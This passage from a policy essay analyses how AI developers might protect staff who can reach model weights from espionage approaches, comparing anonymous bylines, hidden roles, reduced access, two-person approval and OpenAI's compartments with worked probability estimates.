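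Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) extended similar advice to people outside government. It warned that online approaches targeted people who identified themselves as having access to classified or commercially sensitive technology or research, including people in companies and universities. An AI researcher could easily fit that description. According to Professional Security, CPNI advised people not to reveal details of sensitive roles or employers publicly or to contacts they didn't know.

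The U.S. Air Force's *OPSEC and CYBERSECURITY on LINKEDIN* suggests a compromise for people who want recruiters to find them. Instead of giving details of a clearance, they can write "clearance available upon request". This hides the clearance level, but a spy can still tell that the person probably has one. It also warns that a name, a location and a date can become classified in combination even if none is classified alone.

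*My Digital Footprint* (2015), a guide from Britain's NPSA, the successor to CPNI, advises readers to find out what is online about them, change or remove what they can, and keep checking. It recommends extra care for people whose jobs give them privileged access to systems, research projects or intellectual property. It also notes that friends, relatives, clubs and employers add to a person's footprint, so following the advice can't remove everything.

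None of this guidance includes data on whether people who follow it receive fewer approaches. ASIO's count of Australian profiles suggests that many people with sensitive jobs don't do what it advises.

#### First names and job titles

Some British officials publish technical work without their full names. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, does not disclose most of its staff's surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article on attacks that slip instructions into the text an AI model reads. Its writer signed as David C and gave the job title of technical director for platforms research.

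This is the reverse of an alphabetical author list, which gives names and hides roles. Readers can tell that David C has a senior technical job, and journalists can quote the article, but a stranger can't easily find the person by searching for the name on a professional network. The writer also gets less lasting credit, because nobody can reliably connect the article with work from before or after the job. The method is weaker if a former colleague recognises the title or a language model recognises the writing.

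Britain also has a formal process, called avowal, for naming intelligence officials. The first commander of the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations, had worked at GCHQ for nearly 30 years before the government avowed him in 2023. When a new commander took over, GCHQ confirmed the appointment but not the person's identity, because officials were still working through routine security questions, according to The Record's *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*.

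An AI developer could keep new employees unnamed until it had considered each case, since it can easily name someone later but would find it nearly impossible to withdraw a published name. For example, it could wait until an employee had finished security training or had a paper that gave them a reason to be publicly known.

The rest of the government model is harder to copy. An intelligence agency can promote people for work that outsiders never see, and many of its staff stay for decades. AI researchers change employers often and need evidence of their work that they can take with them. Criminal law also enforces government secrecy, whereas a company depends mainly on contracts and the goodwill of its staff.

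### Concealing most staff

A developer could try to conceal nearly everyone, as SSI and GCHQ do. The best argument for this is that a company can't predict whose name will matter. DeepSeek named data annotators and designers who later became authors, and an engineer without access to the weights this year may get it next year. A uniform rule also avoids drawing attention to particular teams, and it gives attackers no new list of names to profile easily with AI.

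Names leak even when a developer tries to conceal them. Concealment works best for people with no public record, but they also lose the most by going without credit. Lack of credit matters less when staff stay longer. If SSI's 20 employees all expect to stay until the project succeeds or fails, they may need little public credit before then. At a large developer where 15% of the research staff leave each year, about 56% would leave within five years, and many of them would soon need to show other employers what they had done. Concealing most staff is therefore more reasonable for a small, stable group than for a company with thousands of employees.

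### Concealing roles that carry access

Another option is to publish names but conceal the roles that give people access to something valuable. The British government comes closest to advocating this. Its advice concentrates on clearances, job titles and sensitive work, and its rules don't require everyone who works in defence to avoid having an online presence.

For the fictional developer, removing roles gave most of the protection that removing both names and roles would give, and staff could still prove they worked on a well-known model.

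However, the developer would have to remove roles from everyone. If it printed a task beside 270 of its 300 authors and left a blank beside the 30 who could read the weights, a reader who worked out the rule could identify all 30. The blanks would then make a better target list than the original credit. An alphabetical list avoids this because it presents every name the same way.

Broad headings are a possible compromise. Suppose the developer replaced its 40-person infrastructure credit with an engineering heading that covered 100 people, including the same 20 access holders and no others. The share of listed people with access would fall from 50% to 20%. Ten approaches would then have a 10% chance of compromising someone, compared with 22% for the original credit and 5% for an alphabetical list. But a future employer would learn much less from "engineering" than from "training infrastructure".

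The policy also has to cover people whose work never appears in a paper. System administrators and employees who approve access requests may describe their jobs precisely on their own profiles. A company that removes roles from its reports but ignores these profiles would protect its researchers better than the people who control the storage. Covering these employees would also require an internal list of sensitive roles, which would itself be valuable to a thief.

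Role concealment does less to protect research secrets, which hundreds of people may know, and nothing to protect staff from harassment.

### What the smaller measures remove and cost

A developer can combine several measures instead of choosing between full disclosure and a team byline. These measures differ a good deal in what they hide and who bears the burden. The private credit record in the table is a hypothetical arrangement in which a company confirms an employee's work to future employers without publishing the record.

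| Measure | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping task-level credits | The link between a person and a task | Names, employer and any roles on personal profiles | Weaker public evidence of each person's work |
| Delaying job announcements | The date of a move, for a few months | The move itself, which friends may reveal early | A short wait for recognition |
| Team byline | Names and roles in new reports | Old papers, profiles and other people's posts | Public credit, especially for junior staff |
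| Private credit record | Nothing by itself | Whatever the company or employee publishes | Administration, and a record that thieves may want |
| Removing home addresses from data brokers | An easy way to find someone's home | The office address and copies held elsewhere | Fees and repeated requests |
| Letting staff choose | The names of those who opt out | Their absence, if earlier reports named them | Incomplete lists and possible pressure on staff |

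Removing home addresses from the records of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details, has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. Nobody needs a researcher's home address to judge a paper, and removing it protects against violence and stalking, though much less against espionage. Removal has to continue for as long as the person might be at risk, because an address can reappear from another source. A developer can pay for this service for all its employees, including those it never names.

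Waiting a few months before announcing a new job is also a small burden. New employees would have time to finish security training and learn who their IT staff are before strangers knew about the move. Their knowledge of their previous employer's methods would also be slightly less current. The company should ask for a delay rather than a permanent ban, because a ban would bring back the complaints about Apple's secrecy.

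#### Private credit records

A private record could restore some of the career value that a team byline removes. When a report came out, the developer would give each contributor a digitally signed statement of what they had done and when. The signature would let anyone check who issued the statement and whether it had been altered. A former employee could use the statement years later, even after a quarrel with the developer, because a new employer could verify it without asking the company.

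A signed statement from the developer would make it harder for candidates to exaggerate their experience. But a fake recruiter could also ask to see it, and would then have signed proof of exactly what the candidate had worked on. The statement should therefore describe contributions without mentioning accounts or permissions, and candidates should show it only after independently checking who the employer is.

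A private record also can't give anyone a public reputation. Conference organisers wouldn't know whom to invite, and journalists couldn't use it to check a critic's expertise unless the critic chose to publish it. The record would help researchers most when they move between companies and less when they apply for academic jobs.

#### Staff choice

Letting staff choose whether to be named allows some people to take credit and others to avoid attention, for example because they have a stalker or relatives in an authoritarian country. But their choices can help identify access holders. Suppose that half of the 30 access holders on the author list opt out, along with 10% of the other 270 authors. Access holders would then make up 15 of the 42 missing names (36%), compared with 15 of the 258 published names (6%). Anyone who could reconstruct the missing names from earlier papers would have a much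 better target list than the published one.

The developer could reduce this problem by asking new employees to choose before they have been named anywhere, and by letting people opt out without giving a reason. It would also have to prevent managers from pressing people to stay unnamed. Letting people choose works best as an exception for personal safety, combined with a list that omits everyone's role.

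### Naming staff and limiting what each person can do

A developer could instead accept that outsiders will learn its employees' names, and make sure that no single employee can give away the model weights. RAND comes closest to advocating this approach. It has not argued for publishing names, but its security benchmarks rely on measures other than hiding them.

The main strength of limiting access is that it doesn't depend on how an attacker found someone. It also works against a spy hired under a false name, an intruder with a stolen password and an employee who decides to steal without outside encouragement. The company bears most of the burden, because it must pay for the security and accept slower work, while its staff keep their public credit.

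To see how much reducing access could help, suppose the fictional developer cuts the number of people who can read the weights from 60 to 12. Half of them are still on the author list and a third are still in the infrastructure credit, so the lists now contain six and four access holders, respectively.

| Source of ten names | Precision with 60 access holders | Chance of reaching at least one | Precision with 12 access holders | Chance of reaching at least one |
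|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all staff | 3% | 26% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Author list | 10% | 65% | 2% | 18% |
| Infrastructure credit | 50% | 99.9% | 10% | 65% |

An attacker with the author list has an 18% chance of reaching an access holder after the cut in access, compared with 26% for an attacker with no list before it. Cutting access therefore protected the company more than hiding every name and leaving access unchanged could have.

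Even after a developer reduces access, the infrastructure credit is still dangerous, because an attacker who approaches ten people listed in it has a 65% chance of reaching someone with access. If one in 20 approaches to an access holder succeeds, the chance of a compromise is 5%. Removing the credit without reducing access also leaves a 5% chance. Doing both would lower it to 1%, so a developer that has reduced access still benefits from hiding roles.

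The calculation assumes that the cut affects every group equally, which is unlikely because researchers can often work through an interface, while someone still has to maintain the storage. If eight of the remaining 12 access holders were in the infrastructure credit instead of four, ten approaches would have an 89% chance of reaching at least one access holder. A company that cuts access should therefore check whether its old credits now single out the few people who still have it.

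Giving fewer people access also lowers the risk from employees who act alone, which hiding their names would not do. If each person with access has a 2% chance of stealing the weights, as Nevo assumes for illustration, the chance that at least one of them does so is 70% with 60 people and 22% with 12.

### What two-person approval adds

Under two-person approval, one employee requests a sensitive action and another must agree before the system allows it. Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets, according to The Korea Daily. If such a rule covered model weights, a thief who controlled one employee with access would still need a second person to copy them.

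Suppose the thief has to compromise two access holders independently. If each approach has a probability q of compromising one, the chance of at least two successes in n approaches is 1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1). For the infrastructure credit after the cut, q is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. Ten approaches have about a 0.1% chance of compromising at least two people, compared with about 5% for at least one.

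| People approached | 60 access holders, one needed | 60 access holders, two needed | 12 access holders, one needed | 12 access holders, two needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from the infrastructure credit | 22% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| All 40 in the infrastructure credit | 64% | 26% | 19% | 1.4% |

Two-person approval is much more effective when few people have access. An attacker who contacts everyone in the infrastructure credit still has a 26% chance of compromising two access holders if there are 60, but a 1.4% chance if there are 12. A company that adds the rule without reducing access leaves a persistent attacker too many possible pairs to target.

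These figures assume that an attacker must also compromise the second person, but an approver may fail to notice that something is wrong. An attacker who has taken over one employee's account can send a believable request in a real colleague's name. If approvers let 30% of such requests through, ten approaches to people named in the infrastructure credit would succeed about 1.5% of the time, or roughly 14 times as often as calculated. The rule's protection depends on how well approvers check requests, so they need to know why a colleague wants access and must be free to refuse a senior person.

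Approvers also become targets, which is a reason to keep their role off public profiles. The approval rule covers only actions that a computer can block, so it can't stop an employee from describing a training method in conversation.

### OpenAI's compartments

To protect research secrets, a developer has to limit what people learn as well as what they can copy. OpenAI began using a system called tenting for some projects, which restricts information to team members approved for that project. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had used tenting for its o1 model and separated code, data and even conversations between teams. OpenAI also added fingerprint checks for some rooms, blocked internet connections by default and kept parts of its systems off outside networks.

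The changes reportedly accelerated after DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that it had allegedly trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. Compartments would not have prevented such training, because ChatGPT's users could see the answers. According to Design & Reuse, OpenAI told the Financial Times that the changes were part of its general investment in security and privacy, and that no single incident had prompted them.

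Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later got better at giving people only the information they needed. Some insiders and observers also worried that measures against Chinese espionage could alienate employees of Asian descent or put them under unfair suspicion. A developer can reduce that risk by basing access on a person's task and applying the same checks to everyone who does that task.

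The compartments also had gaps. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their work, because the company kept most of the code in one repository. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a republication of the Reuters story, explains that the repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights or critical details of its models.

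Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI protected its most important projects and left many others open. Later, in August 2026, the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is a large commitment for a company racing its competitors. A researcher who left in April wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

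Companies also need to limit what each employee can find through internal search tools. The engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which company officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. If so, he could build a target list with better information than any outsider had. AsiaOne reports that the accusation comes from a court filing, and the engineer's lawyers did not respond to a request for comment.

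Compartments make information about roles more valuable to outsiders. Suppose the 200 people who train the fictional developer's next model work in one open group, and any of them could explain its data mixture to a thief. If the company splits them into five closed teams of 40, only one team knows the data mixture, and a thief with a list of names but no roles has a one-in-five chance of choosing someone from that team. A contribution statement that names the data team would remove that uncertainty, so a developer that uses compartments should avoid publishing who is in each one.
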